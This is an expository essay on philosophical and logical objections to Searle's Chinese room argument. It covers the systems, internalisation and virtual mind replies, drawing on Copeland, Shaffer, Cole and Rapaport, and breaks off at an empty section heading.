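# Mathematical and philosophical objections to the Chinese room intuition

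## The person who follows rules without understanding

The Chinese room is a thought experiment, an imagined case used to test a claim. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room and follows written rules for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions in Chinese and think from his replies that they are corresponding with a native speaker. Searle took the case to show that a computer cannot understand a language merely by running a program. The man is the operator, and the rule book is the program he follows, together with its stored data.

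The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who put the number of articles on the case at well over a hundred by the mid-1990s. It also cites the computer scientist Pat Hayes, who defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting Searle. Many critics concede that the operator understands nothing but dispute what follows from that. Others doubt that the operator understands nothing.

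### Searle's scenario

Searle was responding to Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, who had written programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, the program answers no, although this isn't stated in the story. It can do this because it has a stored outline, called a "script", of what usually happens in restaurants.

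Searle used the name "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer understands and has other mental states by virtue of its program. He had no objection to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. He discussed Schank's programs but added that the same argument would apply to any computer simulation of a mental ability. He tested strong AI by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked on the principles that the theory ascribes to all minds.

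Searle imagines himself in a room. He first receives a large batch of Chinese writing, which looks like squiggles to him; he isn't even confident that he could tell it from Japanese. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those of the first. The rules are formal, which means only that he identifies the symbols by their shapes. A third batch comes with more English rules, which specify which Chinese symbols he should hand back in response to which shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program.

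Searle then supposes that the same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any native speaker would. He has become so practised at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that a reader finds his Chinese answers just as convincing as his English ones. Yet it seems to him "quite obvious" that he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese stories. He argues that Schank's computer understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks when he does the same job.

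The English half of the case matters more than it may seem to. It puts understanding and the lack of it side by side in one person, with equally good answers on both sides. If the judgement about the Chinese half is right, then good answers can't be what understanding consists in, and that is a direct challenge to the Turing test. A machine passes this test if judges, exchanging text with it, cannot tell it from a person. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave some specimen exchanges. The respondent declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, finds a checkmate, and takes about thirty seconds to add two five-digit numbers. (The sum is wrong by a hundred, which is the sort of slip a person might make.)

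Ten years later, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) retold the case for *Scientific American*. He drops the English stories, puts the symbols in baskets, and widens the range of conversation. Someone outside asks in Chinese what the operator's favourite colour is. Without understanding the question or his own reply, the operator hands back symbols meaning that it is blue, though he also likes green a lot.

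Searle expected critics to object that understanding comes in degrees. He agreed, saying that he understood stories in English, less well in French, even less in German, and not at all in Chinese. His argument depends only on the two clear cases, English and Chinese.

### Earlier versions

The idea of going inside a thinking machine and finding no thought there is much older than computers. In *Monadology*, which he began in 1714, Leibniz imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another, but nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception is found in simple substances, which have no parts, and not in machines.

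The mill itself may not prove much. In *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, Lodge argues that it adds no premise and only makes vivid how little a mechanical explanation has to work with, namely sizes, shapes and motions. On one reading, which Lodge takes from Stewart Duncan and does not fully accept, the argument rests on an intuition, a judgement about a case that seems true without being inferred from a stated theory. It concludes that such parts don't produce a perception because we cannot see how they would. Lodge also quotes a 1702 reply to Pierre Bayle in which Leibniz warned that failing to conceive of something doesn't prove it impossible, unless one can show where it conflicts with reason. This warning applies equally to later arguments modelled on the mill.

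Turing supplied the idea of a person who carries out a program by hand. In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, he described a "paper machine" for chess, a series of simple instructions in ordinary language for a person to follow. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the operator need not know how to play chess, or even that a string such as "N–QB7" stands for a move. Someone who saw only the moves might well think that a strong player was in the room. During the war, Turing had already written instructions for human "computers" working on German ciphers, who did not need to know what their calculations were for. He drew no conclusion against machines from the operator's ignorance, and he went on to predict that electronic computers would soon hold conversations.

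The closest forerunner is "The Game", a 1961 Soviet science fiction story by Anatoly Dneprov (the pen name of the physicist Anatoly Mickevich). An English translation appears in hardproblem.ru's *A Russian Chinese Room story antedating Searle's 1980 discussion* (2018). In the story, 1,400 young mathematicians attending a congress sit in rows in Lenin Stadium. Each receives binary numbers from a neighbour, performs a simple operation on them and passes on the result, without knowing what the game is for. The narrator's job is to cut every number down to its first four digits.

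The next day Professor Zarubin explains that the delegates had been acting as a Soviet computer, the Ural. The Georgians were its memory, the Ukrainians held the rules of grammar and the Russians held the dictionary. Together they had translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them knows, though one word came out garbled because a bored student had gone home early. Zarubin declares that even the most perfect simulation of machine thinking is not thinking. A delegate named Golovin objects that they had behaved like neurons. Nobody credits a single neuron with thoughts, he says, and a thought is the joint product of many. His objection is an early form of the systems reply, which holds that the whole system understands even though the operator doesn't. Zarubin answers with a joke about "machine superthoughts" filling the air over the stadium, and Golovin sits down. He gave up too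 early, because the joke doesn't show that he was wrong.

Searle's main change was to have one person perform every step. Each of Dneprov's delegates handles only a small part of the computation, as do the citizens in Ned Block's 1978 case of a nation imitating a brain, so it is hardly surprising that none of them understands the whole. Searle's operator can also report his own experience of carrying out the computation, whereas Leibniz's visitor can only look at the machinery.

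### The narrow argument

The case supports two arguments, one about running programs and a more general one about symbols and meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the narrow one in three steps, in which "I" is Searle, or any reader who knows no Chinese:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any computing system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
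2. I could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The word "thereby" is essential because strong AI is the claim that running the program is enough for understanding, not just that some computers happen to understand. A single system that runs the program without understanding would therefore refute strong AI.

The second step has to hold for every program that anyone might propose. If it held only for Schank's, a defender of strong AI could reply that the right program is a better one. This is why Searle lets his opponents give him "any formal program you like". A little notation brings out the structure. Let $R(x,C)$ mean that $x$ runs program $C$, and $U(x)$ that $x$ thereby understands Chinese. Strong AI then implies

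$$\exists C\; \Box\, \forall x\, \big(R(x,C) \rightarrow U(x)\big),$$

or in words: there is some program such that, necessarily, whatever runs it understands. Searle, who is $s$, replies

$$\forall C\; \Diamond\, \big(R(s,C) \wedge \neg U(s)\big),$$

that for every program it is possible that he runs it and does not understand. These two statements contradict each other, so the logic is fine.

It is unclear what is supposed to understand when the program runs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schank attributed understanding to the computer in the title of a 1978 paper, but to the program in the text. If the thing that should come to understand is not the processor, and so not the person who does the processor's job, then Searle's ignorance of Chinese is not a counterexample.

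### The wider argument

The wider argument is about syntax and semantics: the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, as against what the symbols mean. Type "2 plus 2 equals?" into a computer and it will print "4". In Searle's view the computer has no idea that "4" means 4, or that it means anything; the people who write and use the program supply the meaning. His 1990 article turns this into a derivation from three axioms:

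1. Computer programs are formal (they are syntax).
2. Human minds have mental contents (they have semantics).
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

If the argument works, it counts against much more than Schank's programs. Its main target is functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does in a system, not by what the system is made of. A doorstop, for example, is a doorstop because it holds a door, whether it is made of rubber or brick. On the computational version of functionalism, anything that runs the right program has the corresponding mental states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes the operator as an intended counterexample to behaviourism as well, the view that acting intelligently is all there is to being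 intelligent. Whatever procedure he follows, he acts as if he understands but doesn't.

Searle uses the Chinese room to support axiom 3. The first axiom describes what a program is, and hardly anyone denies the second. He says the room "demonstrated" the third, but shortly afterwards he remarks that at one level it is true by definition. These two descriptions are hard to reconcile. If axiom 3 is a matter of definition, the room merely illustrates it, and a functionalist can reply that a running computer is more than syntax in that sense. If it is a substantive claim about what all symbol processing can produce, the room has to provide the evidence, and one man's ignorance of Chinese is weak evidence for so general a claim.

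Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, identifies a missing step in Searle's argument. The story stipulates that the occupant knows English and no Chinese, receives strings of Chinese and English rules for pairing them and for producing output, and performs as well as a competent speaker. If all of this is possible together, it follows only that the occupant lacks the mental states of a Chinese speaker. To reach axiom 3, Searle also needs the premise that if the occupant lacks those states, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content. Shaffer finds no argument for that premise in Searle. He describes a possible world, otherwise like ours, in which meaning emerges from symbol systems once they are rich enough, and he claims that nothing in the story rules it out.

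Searle could answer that however rich the rule book is, the operator still sees squiggles. This is a fair objection to the view that the operator would start understanding Chinese if the rules were complicated enough, but it doesn't count against the view that the meaning is somewhere other than in the operator.

### What Searle did not claim

Searle's answer to whether a machine could think was "obviously, yes", because brains are machines and brains think. He gave the same answer for an artificial machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours. He considered it an empirical question whether a different chemistry, in Martians for instance, could also produce thought, just as it is an empirical question whether photosynthesis can work without chlorophyll. By 1990 he was also mentioning silicon chips and vacuum tubes as possible materials for a thinking machine, and he regarded the matter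 as "up for grabs". He even allowed that digital computers can think, in the trivial sense that a brain counts as one under some description. But he denied that anything could understand solely because it runs the right program.

He did require anything that produces a mind to have causal powers at least equal to those by which brains produce minds, just as an electric engine must match a petrol engine's power output to drive a car as fast. This leaves the material open. A computer simulation, in his view, does not meet the condition just by being accurate, any more than a simulated rainstorm makes anyone wet. But in the 1980 paper he also dismisses stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes as "the wrong kind of stuff", and his only account there of the right kind is that it has the causal powers of brains.

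Searle's conclusion, too, is sometimes stronger than his argument. In 1990 he defined strong AI as the thesis that a computer with the right program *must* be thinking, not merely that it might be. Refuting that thesis leaves open the possibility that such a computer thinks. Yet in 1980 he had claimed that the computer's understanding is "zero", not just partial or incomplete. To get from the refutation to this stronger claim, he has to assume that the computer has nothing relevant apart from its program.

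### Three judgements in one picture

A reader who accepts Searle's argument accepts three separate claims: that the operator doesn't understand Chinese, that nothing else in the room does, and that no computer running the program would. Because the story presents them together, it is easy to miss how much their support differs.

The judgement about the operator rests on introspection, a person's awareness of his own mental states. Anyone who can't read Chinese can look at a page of it, notice that nothing comes to mind, and suppose that matching the shapes by rule would not change this. But that is a prediction, since the reader has never worked through such a rule book. Introspection can also miss things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Larry Hauser's complaint that Searle moves too quickly from seeming to himself to understand nothing to really understanding nothing. Even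 so, this is the best supported of the three judgements.

The operator can introspect only on his own mind, so if he and the paper together made up something that understood Chinese, he would have no way of noticing it. Searle first responds to this possibility with an intuition. He finds it implausible that "the conjunction of that person and bits of paper" might understand, and he suspects that only someone "in the grip of an ideology" could think so. The shift from introspection to intuition is clearest in a variant where the operator works a system of water pipes connected like the neurons of a Chinese speaker's brain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, Searle no longer relies only on the fact that he himself wouldn't understand Chinese. He also relies on our sense that waterworks don't understand things, an intuition that goes back to Leibniz's mill.

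The claim about computers is an inference that depends on both the intuition about the rest of the room and the premise that a computer running the program has nothing relevant that the room lacks. The operator's ignorance isn't enough to support it, because he corresponds only to the computer's processor, while the whole computer, including its memory and stored program, corresponds to the room. Searle insisted in 1990 that his case against strong AI "has nothing to do with common sense". That seems fair for the judgement about the operator, but it is hard to see what besides common sense supports the judgement that nothing else in the room understands, unless he can remove the rest of the room by having the operator memorise it.

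## The systems reply and the step from the person to the whole

The systems reply is probably the most common objection to Searle's argument. Its proponents grant that the operator understands no Chinese but say that the whole system does. Searle's answer, internalisation, is to imagine that the operator memorises the rule book and the stored symbols and does all the working in his head, so that no system is left outside him.

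The two versions of the story need different inferences, and neither is as safe as it looks. When the rule book is on the desk, Searle has to infer that the whole room doesn't understand Chinese because the operator, who is one part of it, doesn't. If the operator memorizes the rule book, Searle has to infer from the operator's lack of understanding that nothing inside the operator understands Chinese either.

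### What is supposed to understand

The systems reply is easiest to defend by comparing the room to an ordinary computer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Georges Rey gave the operator the role of the central processor, which fetches an instruction, carries it out and fetches the next. The scratch paper is then the working memory. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Ned Block (1995) points out that a computer's processor is one chip among many on the main board. If we ever have thinking computers, he says, their processors won't think either, but will be parts of systems that do.

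The systems reply is more persuasive than the phrase "a man plus some paper" suggests. Suppose someone swaps the Chinese rule book for one that plays chess. The operator's work hardly changes, since he still matches shapes and copies marks. Whatever makes the room converse in Chinese rather than play chess is in the book and the notes. Or suppose a questioner mentions a man in a restaurant and three questions later asks whether "he" paid. The record of who "he" is may exist only on the scratch paper, in marks the operator can't read. Robert Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, says his students are especially persuaded by the idea that any intelligence in the room resides in the manual. But a manual on a shelf doesn't answer questions, so the best version of the reply ascribes understanding to the operator, rule book, records and scratch paper together, while the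 operator is carrying out the rules.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the systems reply as the charge that Searle's example makes us focus on the wrong agent. John Haugeland made a similar complaint in a 2002 collection of essays on the Chinese room. According to William Rapaport, who reviewed the collection, Haugeland took Searle to be asking what it would be like to be the central processor of a mind, and found neither the question nor the answer very interesting.

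The systems reply also shifts the question from whether the operator understands Chinese to whether the whole room does. Asked in Chinese whether it understands Chinese, the room will fluently answer "yes", while the operator, asked in English, will say "no". The room's answer can't settle the question, because whether its words express any understanding is the point at issue. The operator can speak only for himself, so the reader has to judge the whole room from outside, using either a theory of understanding or an intuition about what paper can do.

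### From the part to the whole

In his 1993 paper *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, the philosopher Jack Copeland reduces Searle's original argument to one premise and one conclusion. The premise is that no amount of symbol handling enables the operator to understand Chinese, and the conclusion is that no amount of symbol handling by the operator enables the system to understand it. Copeland compares this to arguing that because Bill the cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea, the company he works for hasn't either.

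With $U$ again for understanding Chinese, let $o$ be the operator and $r$ the whole room, and let $o \sqsubseteq r$ mean that $o$ is part of $r$. The inference is

$$\neg U(o), \quad o \sqsubseteq r \quad \therefore \quad \neg U(r).$$

A whole can understand something that one of its parts doesn't. Searle understands English, for example, but his left foot doesn't. So the fact that the person in the room doesn't understand Chinese doesn't by itself show that the whole system doesn't.

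Searle's argument is stronger if he counts all the parts. The man, the book and the scratch paper don't understand Chinese, so nothing seems to be left that could. This inference works for some properties. If no part of a wall contains asbestos, neither does the wall. But it can fail for properties that depend on how the parts work together. In *Copeland on Searle*, Braswell imagines two people who have to work out 5 × 5 + 6, one of whom can only multiply and the other only add. Neither can solve the problem alone, but together they get 31. Each of them knows some arithmetic, though, while nobody in the room knows any Chinese. The brain, which Golovin brought up in Dneprov's story, is a closer comparison because the whole can understand even if none of its parts do. Searle understood English, though presumably no single neuron in his head did.

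Copeland returned to the subject in a 2002 essay, *The Chinese Room from a Logical Point of View*, with the example of a clerk who has no taxable assets in Japan although his organisation may have some. Damper objects that such an organisation is unlike the Chinese room because it is a creation of company law, set up to act as proxy for an individual. This doesn't rescue the inference, since a counterexample only has to share the argument's form. But an argument with a bad form can still have a true conclusion, and Damper's complaint points to the possibility that something special about understanding makes the step safe in this case. Searle would have to say what this is, and the example of the neurons suggests that he would find it difficult.

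In 1990 Searle described a variant of the room called the "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who carry out the operations of an artificial neural network, in which many simple units switch one another on and off. Nobody in the gym speaks Chinese, and Searle concluded that the system as a whole has no way to learn what any Chinese word means. In Copeland's more detailed version, the players might pass one another green tokens to excite and red tokens to inhibit, and change their lists of recipients when a trainer shouts instructions. Copeland thinks the fallacy of reasoning from the people to the whole is even more obvious here than in the room. He seems to be right, since a player passing tokens would be in no position to know what the hall as a whole was doing.

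### Moving the whole into the person

Internalisation is a good answer because it changes the example so that Searle no longer needs the step from part to whole. Once the operator has memorised everything, he can even work outdoors, and Searle says there is nothing in the system "that he does not encompass". The operator still doesn't know that the story is about restaurants and hamburgers. If he doesn't understand, and there is nothing to the system beyond him, it is hard to see what else could understand. Searle needs such memorisation to be possible only in principle, though perhaps nobody could do it in practice.

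As Block points out, the other components are still there but harder to see. The operator used to copy marks from one slip of paper to another, and now he copies them from one mental slip to another. He does the processor's job and also simulates the rest of the machine.

Much depends on whether the operator now *is* the system or merely contains it. If he is the system, Searle has won, because one and the same thing can't both understand Chinese and not understand it. But Searle himself says that the system is "just a part of him", and this must be right. The operator knows English, remembers his childhood and may be wondering about lunch, and none of this belongs to the Chinese program. So the inference is now

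$$\neg U(o), \quad r \sqsubseteq o \quad \therefore \quad \neg U(r).$$

Searle's argument here depends on what Copeland calls the Part-Of principle: if a person can't do something, no part of him can do it. Copeland finds no argument for the principle in Searle, and he offers a counterexample. He imagines AI researchers imprinting a program on a small area of a man's cortex without damaging any of his faculties. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future. The man watches the formulas go in and the proofs come out on a screen, but he doesn't understand any of it. Part of him can therefore prove theorems that he can't.

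Copeland's 2002 example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is that modules in our brains solve the tensor equations that enable us to catch cricket balls. Few good fielders could write down an equation relating tensors, which are mathematical objects that can have many components. Searle could answer that the module doesn't solve anything and just goes through a process that we can describe with equations, as a planet does. That seems a fair objection to the cricket example. It is harder to make against the kidnapped man, whose cortex takes in formulas and produces correct proofs. But his case is imaginary, like the room, and anyone who denies that the room understands may also deny that a patch of cortex proves theorems in the sense that a logician does.

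The Part-Of principle holds in some ordinary cases and fails in others. If a man can't digest milk, no part of him can, because his digesting milk just is his gut's digesting it. But his kidney could go on working for years in somebody else's body, which he couldn't, and his immune system can tell apart two strains of influenza that he has never heard of. The principle holds for understanding if understanding is like digestion, but fails if it is more like the immune system's ability. We can't tell which it is like from the story of the memorised rule book, and anyone who simply assumes it is like digestion has assumed what Searle wanted to prove.

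Searle might insist that the kidnapped man can prove the theorems because a part of him can. Copeland replies that this would mean disregarding the man's sincere denial. The operator's denial that he understands Chinese would then have to be disregarded too, and Searle's whole argument relies on it. Copeland calls the assumption that such denials settle the matter Searle's Incorrigibility Thesis. Searle needs both this thesis and the assumption that a person can do whatever a part of him can, but it is difficult to hold both in the kidnapped man's case.

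Braswell looks for a real example in blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex respond to objects they aren't aware of seeing. One patient steered around all the trash cans and filing cabinets that researchers had placed in a hallway, but couldn't say why he hadn't walked straight. Either a part of him detected the obstacles and he didn't, or he detected them but was wrong about whether he had. Both descriptions are awkward for Searle, though avoiding obstacles is very different from understanding a language.

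Searle could keep the Part-Of principle for understanding alone by saying that only people understand things, never their parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Boden held a view of this kind, that the brain is the causal basis of intelligence but the person is the one who has it. The principle would then be true but useless, because Searle's brain wouldn't understand English either, although its activity produces someone who does. Similarly, even if no part of the operator understood Chinese, his activity might still produce a second mind that did. Searle doesn't take this position, however. Copeland quotes him as finding nothing odd in the statement that his brain understands English.

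The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests a better defence of internalisation by comparing Searle's move with later work on the "extended mind". Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man who has lost much of his memory and relies on notebooks. If Otto can regain an ability by putting information outside his head, then the operator should gain whatever abilities the room had by memorising everything in it. He still doesn't understand Chinese after doing this, so the room never understood it.

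This argument supports the step that Searle otherwise takes for granted. Its weakness is that Otto can read his notebooks. When he looks up an address, he believes it, sets off and is annoyed if it turns out to be wrong. The operator's memorised symbols have no such connection with the rest of his thoughts. Memorising them does let him answer Chinese questions without a book. Whether he should also gain understanding depends on how the new material must be connected to what he already knows, and having both in the same head may not be enough.

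One can also argue that the operator who memorises the rules does understand something. Damper takes up the question, which the psychologist Robert Abelson put to Searle in 1980, of when a person stops merely manipulating rules and starts to understand. Damper learned his multiplication tables by rote, and the more he used them to solve problems, the more he felt he understood multiplication. He admits that the comparison is imperfect. A schoolchild has a teacher and knows that he is doing sums, whereas the operator doesn't know that he is answering questions. This difference seems large enough that Searle's conclusion about the operator still holds.

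### Bits of paper, squiggles and stomachs

Searle was "somewhat embarrassed" to give even the internalisation answer because he found it so implausible that bits of paper could help. His reaction is easy to understand, since a man who knows no French and a French novel together know no more French than the man does alone. But the rule book, unlike a novel, contains instructions for answering questions, and "bits of paper" describes only its material. A brain described as three pounds of wet tissue sounds equally unpromising. We believe that brains understand because we have met people, not because the tissue looks capable of it. Nobody has seen a rule book that let someone hold a conversation by following it, so our sense of what paper can do comes entirely from paper that does much less.

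Searle then considers the objection that the memoriser contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. He replies that they are "not even remotely alike". In his view, the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He considers the Chinese subsystem only a part of the English one, which manipulates meaningless symbols according to rules in English.

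Searle, however, takes what the operator knows about the Chinese symbols, that they are squiggles, and presents it as everything the Chinese subsystem knows. His opponents would say that if the subsystem knows anything, it knows that the man in the story didn't eat his hamburger, because that is the answer it gives when asked. Neither that answer nor the operator's view of the symbols proves what the subsystem knows. A stronger point behind Searle's argument is that the English speaker has seen and eaten hamburgers, whereas the Chinese subsystem has only ever received symbols. This raises a fair question about what gives symbols their meaning and connects them with things like hamburgers, but having the operator memorize the rule book doesn't answer it.

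Searle also accuses his critics of begging the question. As far as he can tell, their only reason for saying that a subsystem understands Chinese is that it passes the Turing test. Whether passing the test is enough is part of the dispute, and he thinks his example shows two systems that pass it, only one of which understands. The charge is fair against anyone who argues from the good answers alone. But Searle's description of the example is open to the same charge, because it assumes his conclusion that the second system doesn't understand.

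Searle uses the stomach to try to show that the reply leads to absurdity. If an input, an output and a program in between are enough for understanding, he says, then organs understand things too, since at some level of description a stomach processes information and runs any number of programs. He anticipates the objection that a stomach takes in food, not information. He answers that, from the operator's point of view, the Chinese contains no information either. It is information only to the programmers and interpreters, who could also treat the input and output of his digestive organs as information. He also cites the computer scientist John McCarthy's claim that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. If this were literally true, Searle argues, minds would be everywhere, and strong AI could not explain what makes a mind different from a thermostat or a liver.

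Searle's stomach example is a good argument against the view that running any program at all is enough for understanding, but defenders of strong AI say that it takes the right program. The room can answer questions and a stomach can't, which is an obvious, though not conclusive, reason to take the room more seriously. Searle's best response is that, with enough ingenuity, an interpreter could read the stomach's contractions as answers in Chinese. Whether this is so depends on how freely one may assign meanings to physical states. If there are strict limits, the example doesn't undermine the systems reply. It doesn't undermine Copeland's position either, because he never says that the room understands.

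### Possible worlds

Shaffer agrees with Searle that the usual systems reply begs the question, and he discusses two versions that do. Some critics say Searle's story is inconsistent, because anyone who could do what the person in the room does would in some sense know Chinese. Others accept the story and say the room understands Chinese. Shaffer says both groups rely on the fact that the symbol handling has the same structure as a native speaker's, without explaining why structure should be enough for meaning.

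Shaffer thinks a modal version of the systems reply, one about what is possible, escapes the charge. The critic only has to claim that meaning could emerge from rich symbol systems in some possible world, not that the room understands. Emergent properties are common (liquidity is one of his examples), and he sees no contradiction in meaning being another. In his view, Searle could repair the argument only by showing that such emergence is impossible, which Searle hasn't tried to do.

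Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, answered that Shaffer had misinterpreted the modal scope of a major premise, and that Searle's argument doesn't contain the error. Scope here means how much of a sentence a word like "possibly" or "necessarily" governs. It makes a great difference to the claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Let $S$ say that a rich system of symbols is running and $M$ that it has meaning. The claim could be either of these:

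$$\Diamond\,(S \wedge \neg M) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Box\,(S \rightarrow \neg M).$$

On the first reading, a program's symbols can lack meaning, and on the second, they always do. Shaffer's world is a counterexample only to the second. Searle needs only the first to refute strong AI, the thesis that the right program *guarantees* understanding. Symbols in Shaffer's world have meaning because of a special law of nature, so that world doesn't show that a program guarantees anything by itself. If Shaffer's objection depends on the second reading, it doesn't address Searle's argument.

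Even to establish the weaker claim, Searle has to describe a possible case in which the program runs and nothing understands. He describes only a case in which the program runs and the operator doesn't understand. If $R$ means "the program runs", $U(x)$ means "$x$ understands", and $o$ is the operator, he has made a good case for $\Diamond\,(R \wedge \neg U(o))$ but needs $\Diamond\,(R \wedge \forall x\, \neg U(x))$, so he also has to rule out understanding in everything apart from the operator. Shaffer is therefore right that a premise is missing, even if his imaginary world isn't the best way to show it. Copeland had already exposed the same missing premise with his examples of the cleaner and the kidnapped man.

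### The burden of proof

Copeland accepts that the systems reply begs the question, and he thinks that Schank's program understands nothing. His own "logical reply" is only that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow. Damper doubts that this is a separate reply, because one can take the systems reply to say merely that understanding *could* reside in the whole system. This is partly a dispute about labels. But a critic who says "could" only has to find a gap in Searle's argument, without giving the separate argument that "does" would require.

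Searle set out to refute strong AI, so he has to show that nothing in the room understands. Internalisation was supposed to show this, but it doesn't without the Part-Of principle. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who defends internalisation, comes close to admitting this. According to Damper, Harnad calls the memorised version decisive and dismisses talk of an understanding system inside the operator as ad hoc, but concedes that such speculations show that the argument "is not a proof".

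Defenders of strong AI also need to support their claim that anything that runs the right program must understand, since the failure of one argument against it doesn't prove it. Their most obvious evidence is the quality of the answers, and Searle takes this kind of evidence seriously. He says that if a robot behaved just like a human over a wide range of situations, we would find it rational and even irresistible to credit it with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thinks we would stop doing so if we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour.

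But this discovery should change our minds only if we already know that running a program doesn't produce understanding. Physiologists may one day be able to account for every English sentence a person utters, and nobody would conclude that the person hadn't understood them. Searle can fairly reply that each of us knows from his own experience that a brain can produce understanding, while nobody knows this about a program. That is a good reason to be less sure that the room understands than that a Chinese speaker does, but not to conclude that the room understands nothing. The story doesn't supply the evidence needed to show that the room understands or that it doesn't, but a critic who claims only that Searle hasn't proved his conclusion just has to point out the gap in his argument.

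## Whether running the rules could create a second mind

The virtual mind reply holds that running the program may create a mind distinct from both the operator and the physical system. Like the systems reply, it grants that the operator understands no Chinese, but it doesn't claim that the room does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its defenders think the question for strong AI should be whether the running computer creates understanding, not whether the computer or the system is what understands.

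In the notation used earlier, strong AI says that there is a program $C$ such that whatever runs it understands Chinese. The virtual mind reply weakens this to

$$\exists C\; \Box\, \forall x\, \big(R(x,C) \rightarrow \exists y\, U(y)\big),$$

or in words: there is some program such that, necessarily, if anything runs it, then something thereby understands Chinese. The one who understands, $y$, need not be the one who runs the program, $x$. Searle's claim that he could run any program without understanding Chinese contradicts the original version, but it is consistent with this one.

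The word "virtual" comes from computing. Rapaport (1990), in *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons*, illustrates it with CASSIE, a program that his research group wrote to model a language user. They wrote it in SNePS, which is itself a program written in Lisp. One of their computers ran Lisp directly, while another needed it translated into C and then into machine code. A programmer working at one of these levels can treat the level below as a machine and ignore everything beneath it. Such a machine is called virtual, though it is real. Patrick Hayes defended this point in a four-way exchange, *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes et al., 1992), by asking Stevan Harnad whether it was a fantasy to say that his Macintosh was running a word processor.

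A video game console can run a clever character who speaks Chinese alongside a stupid one who speaks only English, and the console itself has neither set of traits. A character can therefore have properties that the machine running it lacks. But the example doesn't show that a character can have a mind, since presumably neither character understands anything.

### Whose answers they are

The philosopher David Cole developed the virtual mind reply most fully, in a 1991 paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first objects that Searle says too little about the conversation. Schank's programs answered a few questions about what other people did in restaurants. But Searle meant his conclusion to cover any program, including one that could pass an unrestricted Turing test. People in conversation ask each other personal questions, and Cole's examples include "How tall are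 you?", "Where do you live?" and "What is your attitude toward Mao?"

The answers to these questions are not the operator's. He may be a tall Californian who had toast for breakfast, while the answers describe a short woman in Chengdu who had rice porridge. In Searle's 1990 version, the operator hands out symbols that mean his favourite colour is blue. His real favourite could be red without changing the answer. Cole observes that the operator's beliefs, memories and personality (apart from his industriousness) play no part in producing the answers.

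Cole infers that *if* running the program creates any understanding of Chinese, that understanding belongs to a person distinct from the operator. This person's beliefs and desires would come from the program and its database. We should then expect the operator not to understand Chinese, so his ignorance isn't evidence against such a person. Rapaport reports that Cole also points out that someone else could replace Searle in the room while the conversation continued, and the people outside would still be talking to whomever they had been talking to before.

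Cole's best-known argument adds a second language. Suppose the program can answer in Chinese and also in Korean, and no information passes between the two parts. The Chinese answers express one set of memories and opinions and include a denial of knowing any Korean. The Korean answers express quite different memories and opinions, and deny any knowledge of Chinese. Let $c$ be the Chinese answerer, $k$ the Korean answerer and $o$ the operator. Rapaport's reconstruction of the argument, slightly shortened, is:

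1. $c \neq k$, because the two answerers appear to be different people.
2. $c = o$ if and only if $k = o$, because nothing in the story connects the operator more closely with one than with the other.
3. So either both are identical with the operator or neither is.
4. They can't both be, because then $c$ would be identical with $k$.
5. So neither is identical with the operator.

Rapaport accepts that this argument is valid but thinks identity is the wrong relation. The operator implements both answerers, as one computer can run two programs, and he can do this without their being the same. This is compatible with the conclusion that neither answerer is the operator, but it blocks the inference from there to the claim that the operator doesn't understand Chinese. Rapaport believes the operator does understand it, in the sense that he is carrying out a process that understands it.

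Premise 1 is the weak point, because the evidence that there are two people is the quality of their answers, and Searle doesn't accept good answers as evidence of even one. A novelist can write letters from two characters who were born in different centuries and have never heard of each other. Neither character is the novelist, yet nobody concludes that there are three minds. The comparison isn't perfect, because a novelist understands every word of the letters, whereas nobody in the room understands the Chinese. If the Chinese answers have an author who understands them, it must be the programmers, who may be asleep when the answers are given and may never have thought about rice porridge. Still, Cole's argument shows only whose understanding it would be if there were any, and he needs another argument to show that there is any.

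There might also be one mind with two compartments. Rapaport thinks one could understand a language without understanding that one does, so the Chinese answerer's denial of knowing Korean doesn't rule this out. He offers a better reason for counting two minds. In computer science, a process is a running program together with its current state, which includes the next instruction and the values of the variables. If no information flows between the Chinese and Korean parts, each has its own state, and moving the Korean part to another room would change neither conversation.

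### Several minds in one body

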